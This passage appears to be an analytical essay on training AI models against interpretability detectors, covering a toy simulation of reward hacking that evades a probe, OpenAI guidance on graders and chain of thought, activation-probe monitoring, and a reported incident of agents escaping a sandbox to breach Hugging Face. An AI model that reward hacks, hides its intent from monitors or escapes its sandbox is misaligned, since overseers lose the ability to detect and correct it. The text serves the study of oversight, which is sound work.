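*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's warning about training against a detector. But the post argues that the ratio of real improvement to hidden faults can vary enormously between methods, and that some may fix a lot of misalignment with negligible loss of interpretability.

Its main example is a probe for reward hacking whose score counts towards the reward. The model writes 32 answers, and the probe flags 16. Because the probe is accurate, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty and only rarely reinforces reward hacking that the probe missed. The author ranks four methods from worst to best: differentiating through the probe, using its score as a reward, running it on a frozen copy of the model, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires.

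The argument about the 32 answers holds best at the start of training. Suppose half of a model's answers cheat, and the probe misses 5 per cent of the cheats. An honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5 because it solves half the problems. A cheat earns 1 if the probe misses it and 0 if the probe catches it. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each kind of answer grows in proportion to exp(*rT*), where *r* is its reward and *T* the amount of training:

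| *T* | Honest answers | Caught cheats | Missed cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 15% | 16% |
| 6 | 49% | 2% | 49% |

Cheating drops from 50 to about 30 per cent, then climbs back to 51 per cent, while the probe raises fewer and fewer alarms. The proportion the post describes starts out very good but worsens as the visible cheats run out. This pattern requires the missed cheats to share something that training can reinforce, and honest answers to earn less reward than those cheats. Real cases can turn out much better. In the programming experiments where the probe was only about 80 per cent accurate, the cheating stopped in every run. The author also expects the argument to fail against a superintelligent model that actively works out how to subvert the probe.

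Preventative steering doesn't belong in this ranking because it puts no interpretability reading into the loss or the reward. It weakens monitoring through the shift in activations and the developer's choices, and neither effect automatically grows with more training. In the evil experiment, the projection stabilized in the second half of the run. But steering isn't the better choice in every case, even though it does little harm to monitoring. It reduced hallucination very little, while Goodfire's frozen-copy rewards reduced false claims and left the detection probes working.

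*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about validating with a detector, questions the sharp line between training signals and tests. It argues that nearly everything in an ordinary training objective has some relation to alignment, and that some of these measures are more useful in training while others are better kept for testing. The choice affects how well developers can measure alignment and how often they have to retrain.

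Robust detectors would be the most useful for training. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that detecting misalignment would let researchers iterate, or even train, against their detectors, and that more robust detectors would help more. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise predicts that methods that withstand adversarial pressure will become "active instruments for producing alignment". But a robust detector is also the one a developer would most want to keep for the audit. A developer with only one good detector has more to lose by training on it than a developer with several.

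### What OpenAI says about its own practice

In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought could make the model hide its intent. It advised against strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought in frontier models.

In September 2026 OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives initial guidelines for the safety evidence it thinks developers should have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that the automated graders that score a model's work should not be able to see its step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's own training has not always met this recommendation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally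 grading CoT during RL”* discusses how graders saw this reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitoring.

The guideline concerns written reasoning. A probe that scores activations is another kind of grader, and the guideline as reported doesn't settle whether developers should also keep the model's internals out of the reward. It also doesn't apply to preventative steering, where nothing grades the activations.

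OpenAI relies on activations for monitoring. In August 2026 it described a new multistage system that begins with activation classifiers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, lists activation probes as "Layer 0", ahead of a reviewing model and an investigative agent. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

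Nanda's remark that model internals had not yet proved important, apart from probes for misuse, therefore looks weaker than it did in February. His narrower doubt about lie detectors still stands, because a probe that passes suspicious cases to other reviewers doesn't have to be right on its own. Such a probe must still miss few cases, because if the reviewing model receives only what the probes flag, later stages can't catch what they miss.

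OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Business Today reports that the new safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test is good evidence about the whole system on that incident, but it can't show how the probes alone would perform on later models. The probes may have influenced the training of those models through the runs that developers paused or repaired.

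Developers may soon have to rely more on activation probes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. They measure this indirectly, by how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Checking at both points could reveal that training has weakened a monitor, if the developers also have another way to recognise the behaviour being monitored.

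In the discussion of Nanda's post, one critic feared that Goodfire would sell frontier developers ways to use internals in training, and was relieved when Nanda said that this didn't seem to be the company's main plan. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor, debug and align training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement doesn't require any penalty or reward based on a probe. But once developers change a training run in response to Goodfire's readings, those readings are no longer a fully held-out test of the finished model, and an independent test would need tools that played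 no part in the changes.
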